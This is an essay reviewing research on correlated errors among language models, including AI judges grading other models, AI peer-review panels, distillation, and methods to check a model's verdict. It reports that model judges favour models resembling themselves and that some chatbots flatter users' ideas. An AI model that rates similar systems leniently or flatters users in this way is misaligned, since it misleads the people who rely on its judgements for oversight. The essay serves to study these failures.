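A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will approve the mistake. Kim and colleagues used the answers of each developer's most accurate model as the key for grading all the other models. Every judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own developer. It also underrated better models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed.

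Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the resemblance itself. Their measure, CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), is

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 70% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were independent, both would pick the right option on 49% of the questions (0.7 × 0.7) and the same wrong option on 3% (0.3 × 0.3 / 3), so chance agreement is 52%. If they actually agree on 76%, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracy implies, and 1 is the maximum. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, so a model split 51 to 49 between two options isn't treated as completely disagreeing with one split 49 to 51.

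Nine models then judged other models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them. The correlation between score and resemblance was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for the graded models' real accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the small Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Using a judge from a different company is therefore not enough to avoid this bias, since that judge can resemble the graded model just as closely.

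Goel and colleagues also found, like Kim and colleagues, that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. This would be a reason to doubt that better models will make better panels, but the finding depends on the tests being correct.

### Faulty answer keys

If a test's answer key lists a wrong answer as correct, every model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and they all seem to have made the same mistake. This matters more when the models are more accurate.

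Suppose two unrelated models take a test with four options per question, their wrong answers are spread evenly across the options, and the answer key is wrong on 5% of questions. If each model actually answers 60% of the questions correctly, they will give the same answer on 37% of the questions where both are marked wrong, slightly more than the 33% expected with a perfect key. If each answers 90% correctly, they will agree on 78% of those questions. The better models rarely both make a real mistake on the same question, so most of the questions where both are marked wrong are ones where the key is wrong. Part of the apparent rise in shared errors among better models could therefore come from correct answers that were marked wrong.

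Ding found some questions of this kind. All four models missed six of the 46 questions, and on one of those six they all answered D when the answer key says B. The Colombian benchmark had passed several rounds of expert review, yet one of its hardest questions had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Other questions that nearly every model failed referred to a resolution that the prompt did not include, or to a court ruling issued after the models were trained.

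Faulty answer keys do not seem to be the main cause, however. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open-weight models for rough estimates of 529 quantities. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%. In their study of false agreement, Gorbett and colleagues found that models' errors had a correlation of 0.28 on simple curated statements, such as which of two numbers is larger, where the answers are almost beyond dispute. The correlation was 0.24 on the dataset with the least reliable labels. If bad labels were producing most of the correlation, it should have been higher on that dataset than on the simple statements.

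### Allowing for difficulty

Difficulty is a more serious rival to shared training. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, collected results for 395 models on 27,842 questions and found a median CAPA of 0.498, about the same as for the pair of 70% models. Zinner then allowed for difficulty using item response theory, which psychologists developed for designing exams. Its usual formula is

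P(model answers correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Software finds the values that best fit everyone's answers. The residual is the actual result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) minus the predicted probability, and it captures how far a model did better or worse on a question than its ability and the question's difficulty would suggest. The median correlation between two models' residuals was −0.018, practically nothing.

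CAPA and the residual correlation are different statistics, so the gap between 0.498 and −0.018 doesn't measure how much of the agreement is due to difficulty. Still, a typical pair's errors look unrelated once the formula has accounted for difficulty. Only 3,253 of the 77,815 possible pairs had answered enough of the same questions to be compared. Zinner also had ten models answer the same 1,500 new questions. In that test, a small dependence between models of different families remained after adjusting for difficulty (0.068, with an interval from 0.039 to 0.093).

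The adjustment can hide shared mistakes because it estimates a question's difficulty from the models' own answers. For example, ten models might all have picked up the same false belief about a drug, and nine of them might miss a question about it that any pharmacist could answer. The software then rates the question as very hard and predicts that a typical model will get it wrong. Because the nine failures match this prediction, the residuals are small, and the correlation no longer shows the shared false belief.

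*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalyses the same two leaderboards as the study by Kim and colleagues, which Garg also worked on. When the researchers adjusted for question difficulty, most of the correlations shrank and some turned slightly negative, much as Zinner found. But they also proved that for any pattern of right and wrong answers, one can find hidden properties of the questions that make the models look independent. A flexible enough adjustment will always remove the correlation, so its removal can't by itself show that the models are independent.

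Jo and colleagues showed how this happens using much simpler programs. They trained 57 programs to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests, which work in the same way and can be expected to make similar errors. When the researchers estimated difficulty from the forests alone, the forests' errors seemed unrelated, because any case they all got wrong counted as hard. When the researchers added programs of other types, some of those cases turned out not to be hard for every program, and the correlation among the forests' errors appeared. Similarly, the errors of OpenAI's models on HELM looked unrelated until the researchers added models from other companies to the analysis.

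Jo and colleagues therefore leave the question open for HELM, where the models may be independent or may all be so similar that no one can tell whether they are. They are more definite about the Hugging Face leaderboard, where the models fell into two groups. The groups roughly matched who had built the models and from what, and neither overall accuracy nor strength in particular subjects could explain them, so at least some of the shared error there is linked to a model's origin.

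Zinner, by contrast, found that grouping models by shared failures hardly matched grouping them by developer. Both findings can be true if a model's lineage matters but its developer's name is a poor guide to that lineage. Many models on Hugging Face are modified versions of another developer's model.

### People as an outside measure

A misconception shared by models can't distort a measure of difficulty based on human answers. Kohli measured difficulty by how much 100 people disagreed about each item, and found that it explained only 6.8% of his panel's shortfall, or 13.5% with finer grades of difficulty. If the same items are hard for people and models, difficulty would leave most of the shared error unexplained.

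Models and people often find different questions hard. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found mostly weak correlations between difficulty estimated from models' answers and human measures of difficulty. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), people did best on visual questions and worst on mathematics and reasoning, while models did the reverse. Across 19 types of question, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Results for people and models were more alike in *The Shared Word* (2026), a test with Dutch word puzzles, where models generally did better on puzzles that more people had solved. But GPT-5.6 Sol still solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three human attempts had failed.

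Adjusting for difficulty by human disagreement leaves in the difficulties that only models have, while adjusting by the models' answers removes their shared misconceptions. The share that difficulty explains probably lies between Kohli's small figure and Zinner's large one. If a question is easy for people but hard for every company's models, the models must have something in common that makes it hard. Part of the dispute is over whether to call this difficulty or shared error, but in either case the models' agreement misleads a person who relies on it.

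Difficulty also doesn't easily explain why models go wrong in the same direction. If a quantity is merely hard to estimate, we would expect some guesses to be too high and others too low. Fortuna and Bertalanič recorded how many powers of ten each estimate was above or below the true value. All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, so their answers shifted towards about a million. After they removed this common tendency, the errors of two different models still had a correlation between 0.60 and 0.69, and models of the same family were not noticeably more alike than others. Fortuna and Bertalanič are careful not to attribute this to training. A misleadingly worded question could also push unrelated models the same way, just as a tempting wrong option can attract unrelated students in an exam.

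Comparing models with people can also expose a bias in judging. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), model judges and people both rated how verbose some replies were. The judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with the raw length of the reply, compared with 0.44 for the people's ratings. Pooling several judges doesn't remove a bias they all share, and without human ratings their close agreement would look like accuracy.

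### How training could pass on an error

Researchers usually suggest four ways in which training could give different models the same errors, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

One possible cause of shared mistakes is overlapping training text. Developers all draw on the public web, so every model trained on it will probably learn the false claims that are common there. To measure the effect, someone would have to train otherwise identical models on separate collections of text and compare their mistakes. The leaderboard studies compare finished models instead, many of them from companies that don't disclose their training data, so the role of shared text is still a very plausible inference rather than a measured effect.

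Preference data could also make models lenient towards the same ideas, if the people who compare replies for different companies have similar tastes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a mild preference for agreeable replies, which would be one such taste, but their study does not show whether it makes models' errors more alike.

Developers also tune their models to do well on the same well-known benchmarks, which could give the models the same strengths and gaps, though this too is an inference. If several models have learned a benchmark's faulty answers, any study that uses its answer key will count those shared mistakes as correct.

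Distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher", is the only route to shared mistakes that researchers have tested directly. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained teacher models to end a list one item too early, which the students almost never did before distillation. The students then wrote their own outputs, and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every token so that training could move the students' probabilities towards them.

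Whether the students picked up the fault depended on how the training measured the distance between the two sets of probabilities. There are two standard formulas, each of them a sum over all possible tokens:

forward: sum of P(teacher) × log(P(teacher) / P(student))

reverse: sum of P(student) × log(P(student) / P(teacher))

The students made the error 13 to 23 percentage points more often with the forward version, but less than 0.05 points more often with the reverse version at the usual settings. The forward formula gives weight to whatever the teacher does, while the reverse formula multiplies the correction by the student's probability of doing the same. If the teacher ends the list early with probability 0.9 and the student with probability 0.001, the push towards the error is about a hundred times weaker with the reverse formula.

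The protection is only partial. Some students adopted the error after longer training with the reverse formula. Students from one family already made the error occasionally, and they adopted it quickly. A teacher can thus most easily reinforce a mistake that the student already makes occasionally.

*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) studies distillation in models that classify sprays of particles from physics experiments. In all 30 pairings of teacher and student, the distilled student repeated more of the teacher's mistakes than the same student trained without a teacher. But distillation removed many more mistakes than it added. If the same is true of language models, distillation may make a student a better judge while making its agreement with its own teacher less informative than its accuracy suggests.

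Distillation between rival companies' models is common. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents, including research papers, patents and company disclosures, for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

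*US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers, in turn, now build products on Chinese open models. A panel with one American and one Chinese model could therefore contain a teacher and its student. These reports show that developers build on each other's models, but not how many of the teachers' errors came through, particularly because Alibaba's researchers refined and scored the material before training on it.

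### Does a model from another family help?

Gorbett and colleagues tested the usual advice to get a second opinion from a different model family. Their 15 open-weight models came from five families and had between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They got verdicts on each claim from the models' own yes-or-no answers and from probes, which are simple classifiers trained to tell true claims from false ones by a model's internal activity. The family comparison uses two types of probe, so it concerns the models' internal activity and not the answers a user would see.

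| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

With both types of probe, pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated. But the share of false claims that both models accepted hardly changed, and with the logistic probes it rose slightly. This was partly because two of the families contained only one model each. Those two models could appear only in mixed pairs, and they were less accurate than average, which made mixed pairs look worse than they should.

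The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with the three larger families. With the mass-mean probes, false agreement was 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for mixed pairs. With the logistic probes, there was no difference. About half of the 9.8% was overlap that independent errors would have produced, given how often each model was wrong, and pairing models from different families can't reduce that half. The other half came from correlated errors, and it fell only from 4.9% to 3.8% in mixed pairs. When the researchers also matched the models by size, no reliable difference remained.

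Individual pairs of models ranged from 0.5% to 29% false agreement, so the choice of pair matters a great deal, though knowing the models' families is little help in making it. If one idea in ten is sound, and two judges each approve 90% of sound ideas and 30% of unsound ones, lowering the correlation between the judges from 0.36 to 0.26 would raise the chance that an idea they both approve is sound from 36% to 39%.

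Accuracy made a bigger difference here too. The mass-mean probes had a false agreement of 9.1%, compared with 13.3% for the models' own answers, almost entirely because the probes were right more often. Their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers (0.28 against 0.25), which suggests that the overlap doesn't come only from how models word their replies. The researchers also trained a detector on both models' internal activity to pick out false claims that both had accepted. Probes trained only to tell true from false did this better. Given one shared error and one true claim, they ranked the error as more suspicious 90% of the time, compared with 82% or 83% for the detector.

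### What contradictions reveal

People who use models as judges usually have no answer key, so they can't calculate the rate of false agreement. Gorbett and colleagues partly work around this by giving each model a claim and its opposite in separate requests. Exactly one of the two is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. The consistency floor is the share of pairs in which both models accept both claims, and the true rate of false agreement can't be lower than this.

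Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them, so false agreement is 10%. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim, so the consistency floor is 6%. In the other 4, both accept the false claim and reject the true one, which the researchers call a shared flip. Swapping which claim is true would not change any of the answers, so the unlabelled answers cannot expose a shared flip or raise the floor without an additional assumption about which claims are true.

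The check catches less false agreement as models become more consistent. In the models' written answers, it exposed 30% to 78% of the false agreement, depending on the dataset, after correction for the models' tendency to say yes. With probes trained on both claims of each pair, it exposed as little as 5%. That training had trained the probes to accept one claim and reject the other, so they seldom contradicted themselves even when wrong.

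The test also needs true opposites, which are harder to write for a research proposal than for a comparison of two numbers. For example, "The method will work on large datasets" and "The method will work only on small datasets" could both be false. Two models that reject both would then not be contradicting themselves, and two that accept both would each have made two mistakes. Even with perfect opposites, a misconception that two models learned from the same text or the same teacher would probably appear as a shared flip.

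## Do panels of AI reviewers correct one another?

Most of the evidence on shared errors so far comes from short questions with an answer key, which are far simpler than judging research. Peer review is a closer match. Conferences and journals ask several people to read each paper because they expect each reader to notice something the others miss. The resulting reviews and decisions also give researchers human judgements to compare with the models' judgements.

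### Eight models and three people

Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences from 2021 to 2025. They compared the models with people at four stages: the independent reviews, the rebuttal (the authors' reply), the reviewers' discussion, and the area chair's decision. The model families were Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Qwen, GLM and Kimi, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026).

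Individual models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores as closely as other humans' scores did, and Kimi K3's agreed most closely. But all eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as human reviewers' errors.

The formula for the effective number of votes connects these findings. Suppose a model's errors are as large as a person's, and the error correlation is 0.12 among people and 0.37 among models. The average score of eight models then has (1 + 7 × 0.37)/8 = 0.45 times the error variance of a single reviewer, about the same as the average score of 2.7 people. Even an unlimited number of such models would match only about 3.5 people. The published ranges are consistent with a correlation among models of roughly 0.3 to 0.5, which includes the 0.39 that Kohli measured on much simpler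 tasks.

Models that share errors can still disagree widely. Among Leysen and colleagues' six AI reviewers, four rated 80% to 99% of the papers a weak accept or better, while the other two did so for 7% to 17%. Rank correlations between pairs of reviewers' ratings ranged from 0.15 to 0.66. An editor therefore can't conclude from a wide spread of scores that the reviewers make different errors.

The eight models also missed many of the same weaknesses. Even when Wei and colleagues pooled all the models' reviews, the combined set lacked 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

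### Reading one another's reviews

When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings, Newsroom America reports. Discussion is supposed to let reviewers learn about flaws they missed, but the models' shared errors persisted through the rebuttal, the discussion and the decision.

Suppose three models give a paper 8, 7 and 6 out of 10, and it deserves a 4. If they all settle on 7 after a discussion, their average is still three points too high, but the scores no longer reflect any uncertainty. An editor who sees three 7s will probably feel more confident, without good reason. Discussion can correct the score only if at least one of the models has noticed the problem and the others agree that it is one.

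Human reviewers also converge. *The Review Lottery* describes a study of ICLR in which disagreement between reviewers fell by 9% to 10% after the rebuttal. At a conference on language processing, a reviewer's final score depended largely on their first score and how far it was from the other reviewers' scores. A large randomised trial found no evidence that whoever opens the discussion has disproportionate influence, so people seem to adjust to one another rather than follow the first speaker. Some of this convergence is justified, because a rebuttal can answer a criticism. But agreement after a discussion is weaker evidence than the same agreement before it, whether the reviewers are people or models.

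In another experiment, nine models acted as area chairs. All nine disagreed with the conference's real decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. This comparison favours the human reviews because the conference had used them to make its decisions. A model that reads them sees most of the grounds for a decision, even if the decision was wrong.

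Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including making the models more diverse, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None of them both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores. Both conditions matter, because adding a random number to each model's score would make the errors less correlated without making the panel any better. Discouraging conformity may stop a model from dropping a correct objection, but it can't supply an objection that no model has thought of.

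Tests in other settings give similar reasons for caution. In *The Cost Of Consensus* (2026), teams of ten copies of a small model debated hard questions for three rounds, but the models did better when they corrected their own answers in isolation. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes an evaluation of software that supports decisions about treating children. Panels of different models agreed with physicians no more closely than the best single judge did, and the judges agreed with one another more than with the physicians.

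Developers can make AI reviews more varied. *ScholarPeer* (2026) presents a system in which several agents search the literature and question a paper before writing a review. Its reviews scored 0.31 on a measure of diversity, while the other automated systems scored at most 0.25 and human committees scored 0.43. The developers attribute the variety to slightly different searches in each run. More varied reviews may well cover more of a paper's problems, but the diversity score doesn't show whether their errors are independent.

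### AI reviews that beat the experts'

In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) reached a much more favourable conclusion about AI reviews. They used 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, which pays outside experts to help university researchers improve a draft before they submit it to a journal. The experts had written 134 reviews, and 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated the reviews they received as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each manuscript twice, once with the instructions given to the experts and once with a purpose-built prompt and web search.

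OpenAI's GPT-5.5 compared the human and AI reviews in both orders and preferred the AI review every time. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that three former journal editors, who did not know that one review in each pair came from a model, chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. The AI reviews also contained about a third as many incorrect claims about the manuscripts. King, who directs the Harvard institute that developed rapidPeer, had no obvious interest in finding that its reviewers did worse.

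The AI judge is the weakest part of this evidence. King and Worthington used a judge from a different company so that it would not be grading reviews by a related model. But Goel and colleagues found that judges favour models similar to themselves, and that models from different companies can be very similar. King and Worthington also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, and the AI reviews kept their advantage. This largely rules out a preference for familiar prose, but the judge and the AI reviewers could still have similar criteria for what a good review contains, such as a long list of technical checks.

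In *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026), GPT-5.5 first made its overall choice between reviews without the manuscript, so it could not check whether a criticism was accurate. In a later check that included the manuscript, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs. The editors also preferred the AI review, but less often, in 87% of 30 judgements. With so few judgements, the true figure could easily be anywhere between 70% and 95%.

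In *Is AI review better than human review?*, the computational biologist Heng Li (2026) doubts that the editors could judge the reviews' scientific depth, arguing that they had not read the papers as closely as an author or a reviewer would. He prefers studies in which authors judge the reviews, but their results conflict. In one, authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. In the other, a survey at the 2026 AAAI conference, authors preferred AI reviews on most criteria but complained that the AI reviews were nitpicky, too long and poor at judging the big picture. Li acknowledges that authors are not neutral either, since they may prefer whichever review requires less work from them.

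Specialists who had no stake in the papers provide better evidence. In Kim, Yoon and colleagues' *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored about the same as the best human. All three models made more incorrect criticisms than that reviewer, unlike the newer model in King and Worthington's test. The expert ratings still support the central claim that a single AI review can be as good as a very good human one.

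### What an extra review adds

King and Worthington compared individual reviews, whereas Wei and colleagues asked how much a group of reviews finds in total. A model can do better than humans in the first comparison and worse in the second. Suppose a paper has 20 weaknesses, and each human reviewer finds 5 of them at random while each AI reviewer finds the same 8. Adding human reviewers would then usually uncover more weaknesses, but adding AI reviewers would not.

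| Reviewers | Weaknesses found, on average |
|---|---|
| One human | 5 |
| One AI | 8 |
| Three humans | 11.6 |
| Three AIs | 8 |
| Two humans and one AI | 13.3 |

The AI review is better than any human review, but a second AI review adds nothing. The best panel of three has one AI reviewer and two people. The AI reviewer lists 8 weaknesses, including many that the two people would miss.

Real AI reviews overlap less than this, but Kim, Yoon and colleagues found the same pattern. They compared every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper. About 21% of these pairs made the same point when both reviews came from AI, compared with about 3% when both came from people. Part of the gap comes from length, because the models could list at most five criticisms, while the human reviews averaged nearly nine. Two reviews that share one point have one match in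 16 comparisons if each makes four criticisms, but one in 81 if each makes nine. Allowing for the average lengths, I estimate that the overlap between AI reviews is still about three times as high as between human reviews.

One model raised 27% of the points that human reviewers had made, and three models together raised 46%. The three would have raised 61% if they had found points independently and every point had been equally easy to find. Together they criticised the same part of the paper for 83% of the human reviewers' points, but often made a different criticism.

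Replacing one person on a panel with a model reduces the variety of points only slightly. A second human reviewer repeated 25.8% of the first one's points, and an AI reviewer repeated 27.1%. The larger loss comes from adding a second and third model. King and Worthington state that they did not measure the collective consequences of switching to AI reviewing, so their result doesn't support replacing a whole panel.

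### Repeated criticisms at real conferences

Many human reviewers now write with a model's help, so human panels may be losing variety too. To measure this, Gusev (2026, *Twice-Told Critiques*) used GPT-6 Luna to list the problems raised in each review and match those that appeared in several reviews of the same paper. The overlap between two reviews is the number of problems they share divided by the number in the shorter list. For example, if one review raises seven problems, another raises nine, and they share one, the overlap is 14%.

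| | ICLR 2026 | ICLR 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between two reviews | 12.0% | 21.3% |
| Problems per review | 7.20 | 7.31 |
| Different problems in three reviews | 19.92 | 18.98 |
| New problems added by a third review | 6.12 | 5.46 |

Although the overlap rose by more than three quarters in a year, an extra reviewer is still well worth having, because about 75% of the problems in a third review were new, down from 85%.

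Gusev then used a detector of machine-generated text to flag reviews. Two flagged reviews of the same paper overlapped 4.5 points more than two unflagged ones in 2026 and 2027, and the gap across five journal sources was 5.4 points. Similar wording explains little of this, because having a model rewrite older human reviews raised their overlap by less than one point. Among reviews from before ChatGPT, those with the highest detector scores overlapped no more than the others, or only negligibly more, so the detector doesn't simply pick out people who make common criticisms.

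This doesn't prove that models caused the rise. The detector also flags 39.5% of human reviews that a model has only polished. Overlap between unflagged reviews rose too, from 10.8% to 14.5%, though some of those reviews may contain a model's criticisms in a person's own words. A model also did the matching, but three other models found differences in the same direction.

### Criticism from the appendix

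AI reviewers share a tendency to find faults in the appendix, where authors put technical details and additional experiments. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (Ghosh, Saim and Jiang, 2026) tested two OpenAI models and two Anthropic models by having them review recent conference papers. On ICLR 2027 submissions, 62% of the weaknesses they listed relied at least partly on the appendix, compared with 8.4% in human reviews from 2021 to 2024. Every AI review contained at least one such criticism, as did about a fifth of the human reviews.

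The difference is smaller for criticisms that rely on the appendix alone, at 14.2% for the models and 4.4% for people. Many of the others compare a claim in the main text with details in the appendix, which is sensible for a reviewer to do. The models' papers also had longer appendices, of at least 15 pages rather than at least 10, so there was more to criticise.

The models' omissions matter more for a panel. The models almost never criticised a paper's opening pages, where the authors explain the problem and why it matters, though people often did. If several models accept the authors' framing and go on to check the numbers, they can write long, accurate reviews without considering whether the research question makes sense. This could be one reason Wei and colleagues' panel missed so many human criticisms, though neither study tested the connection.

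Criticisms involving the appendix have recently become more common. They made up less than 30% of GPT-5's criticisms, compared with about 60% to 70% for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. In human reviews, the share rose from 6.1% in 2024 to 11.3% in 2025 and 27.6% in 2026. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that reviewers are passing on criticisms from the models they use, but the only evidence is the timing.

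### Human reviewers as the standard

All these comparisons treat human reviews as the standard, but human reviews are inconsistent. In the NeurIPS double-review experiment of 2014 and its repeat in 2021, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted, as Kim, Yoon and colleagues note. *APRES* (2026) reports that committees of models disagree less often and calls their verdicts a more reliable signal of quality, but the committees could also agree because they share the same errors.

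Preferences that human reviewers share are a more serious problem for Wei and colleagues' result than random noise in the human scores. They compared both models and people with independent human ratings, so noise in those ratings lowers the agreement of both. But if people rarely read appendices and models do, several models may mark a paper down for a real error that every human reviewer missed. The study would then count the models' correct scores as a shared error, as happens when a multiple-choice test has a faulty answer key.

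The count of missed weaknesses also leaves out problems that only the models raised. Kim, Yoon and colleagues found that no human reviewer had raised 26% of the AI criticisms. The scientists judged 81.8% of these to be correct, about the same as for the other AI criticisms (84.4%), though the AI-only criticisms were somewhat less likely to be highly significant. Human reviewers in the same study repeated only about a quarter of each other's points, so they also miss many criticisms that other humans raise.

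In mathematics, anyone can check a counterexample, so a criticism can be indisputably right even if no referee has made it. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) that many colleagues now run drafts through a model before posting them and sometimes catch serious mistakes. He also gives figures for counterexamples found in 656 preprints from before August 2026. A central claim needed reworking in 5.95% of the preprints, and another 30.49% had an easily repaired error.

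Adding AI reviewers to collect more such criticisms also adds false alarms. In *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026), going from four to ten reviewers based on Claude Opus 4.7 raised the average number of comments per paper from 38 to 94 and the number of false alarms from 9 to 29. More than a third of the additional comments were false alarms, compared with about a quarter of the original ones.

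Checking an AI reviewer's criticisms may be a better use of the same computing than generating more of them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review*, tested both approaches on 271 papers. With a standard AI reviewer, 15.5% of the reviews contained a major criticism that the evidence did not justify. Generating more criticisms raised this to 17.3%, while checking each one against the paper and then searching for omissions lowered it to 8.1%. Models decided which criticisms were justified, so these figures may contain errors that the models share. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, avoid relying on human or model opinion by inserting known contradictions into papers and counting how many an AI reviewer finds.

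## What makes a model's verdict worth more?

Some checks on a model's verdict take only minutes and remove influences unrelated to the idea, such as the user's hopes. Checks that take longer measure how often the model is wrong. The most decisive checks test the idea itself, so the result doesn't depend on any model's opinion.

### A fresh request, framed both ways

*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* gives a procedure for people who think they have made a discovery with a chatbot's help. They should take the idea to a model they have never discussed it with, ideally from a new account, or else with memory and personalisation switched off. Before seeing the answer, they should decide how much weight to give it. They then attach a document with the idea and its evidence, and use a fixed prompt that doesn't reveal whose work it is. The prompt mentions that some people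 wrongly believe they are doing novel research, and asks for a critical analysis and the probabilities of several hypotheses about the project. If the answer is critical, they should not show it to the first chatbot, which would probably persuade them that the criticism is wrong.

This removes the earlier praise, the stated author and most signs of what the user hopes to hear, but not the model's own leniency. One reader tried the prompt on their own essay, a self-described "crank-flavored" argument that ageing extends lifespan. Gemini 2.5 Pro flattered it lavishly, even from a new account. GPT-5 Thinking was somewhat more critical, and Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the reader's own opinion. eggsyntax replied that Gemini was too easily sycophantic even with this prompt and planned to stop recommending it. Newer models have replaced all three, but a user still can't tell from a single answer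 how lenient their model is.

Another reader objected to deciding in advance how much weight to give the model's verdict, and thought it better to engage with its arguments. eggsyntax answered that people in this position have already had plenty of feedback on details but lack a judgement of the whole, and that without a prior commitment they can easily dismiss one they dislike. I think both are right about different parts of the model's reply. A user can't check the overall verdict directly, so its weight shouldn't depend on whether they like it, but specific arguments deserve attention whatever the user decided beforehand.

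The replies also suggest having a model search for earlier work on an idea rather than asking it whether the idea is novel. The search is more informative because models readily call an idea novel when asked.

Even a neutrally worded request can favor one answer, so a cautious user can make two requests that favor opposite answers. In one conversation, the user says that a colleague wants to fund the proposal, and in another that the colleague wants to turn it down. If the verdict matches the colleague's view both times, the user should ignore both verdicts.

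The lenient and strict prompts in *SoundnessBench* show roughly how useful such a pair is. The table assumes that every proposal approved under the strict prompt would also be approved under the standard one.

| Verdicts | Sound proposals | Unsound proposals | Likelihood ratio | A 30% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved under both prompts | 36.2% | 19.9% | 1.82 | 44% |
| Approved under the standard prompt only | 55.6% | 54.1% | 1.03 | 31% |
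| Rejected under both prompts | 8.2% | 26.0% | 0.32 | 12% |

More than half of the proposals would get a split verdict, which is almost no evidence of whether they are sound. Someone who asked only the lenient question would have counted all of those as approvals. Keeping only the verdicts that are the same under both framings removes them, but a consistent approval is still fairly weak evidence, because a model that has misunderstood the idea will misunderstand it under either framing.

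### When a second model disagrees

If two models give incompatible answers, at least one of them must be wrong, however similar the models are, so disagreement can expose an error. Agreement doesn't prove that an answer is true, because the models may share a mistake.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, turned this into a measurement. One model answers a question, and a second model reads the answer without writing anything. At each token, the second model has a probability for the token that the first model chose. The researchers average the logarithms of these probabilities and calculate

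cross-model perplexity = e^(−average log probability).

A high value means the second model assigned the answer a low probability. In one example, Llama-3-8B confidently gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, but Qwen2.5-7B assigns that date a low probability.

On multiple-choice questions from many subjects, a second model's surprise at the first model's answers was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 73% of the time. The first model's own uncertainty was higher for the wrong answer 59% of the time, where chance is 50%. The gain was largest when Qwen-7B read OLMo-7B's answers. OLMo's own uncertainty was no better than chance, while Qwen's surprise was higher for the wrong answer 90% of the time. The second model didn't have to be larger or better for this to work. On trivia questions, however, the answering model's own uncertainty often did as well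 or better. All seven models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to current chatbots.

On arithmetic problems, Gorbett and Jana also asked the second model directly whether the answer was correct, which worked far less well than measuring its surprise. Most chatbots don't show the token probabilities needed to measure surprise, but a user can give the second model the original question without the first model's answer and compare the two replies. According to Gorbett and Jana, methods of this kind detect errors better than theirs but use ten to a hundred times as much computing, which hardly matters when checking a single idea.

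A disagreement about quality takes more care to interpret than one about a fact. If one model accepts a paper and another rejects it, they may agree on every flaw and differ only in strictness, so the user has to compare their reasons. Comparing models also can't expose an error that both make. Asking each model about a claim and its opposite catches some shared errors, but attempts to make panels of AI reviewers more independent have mostly failed.

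### Objections that someone can check

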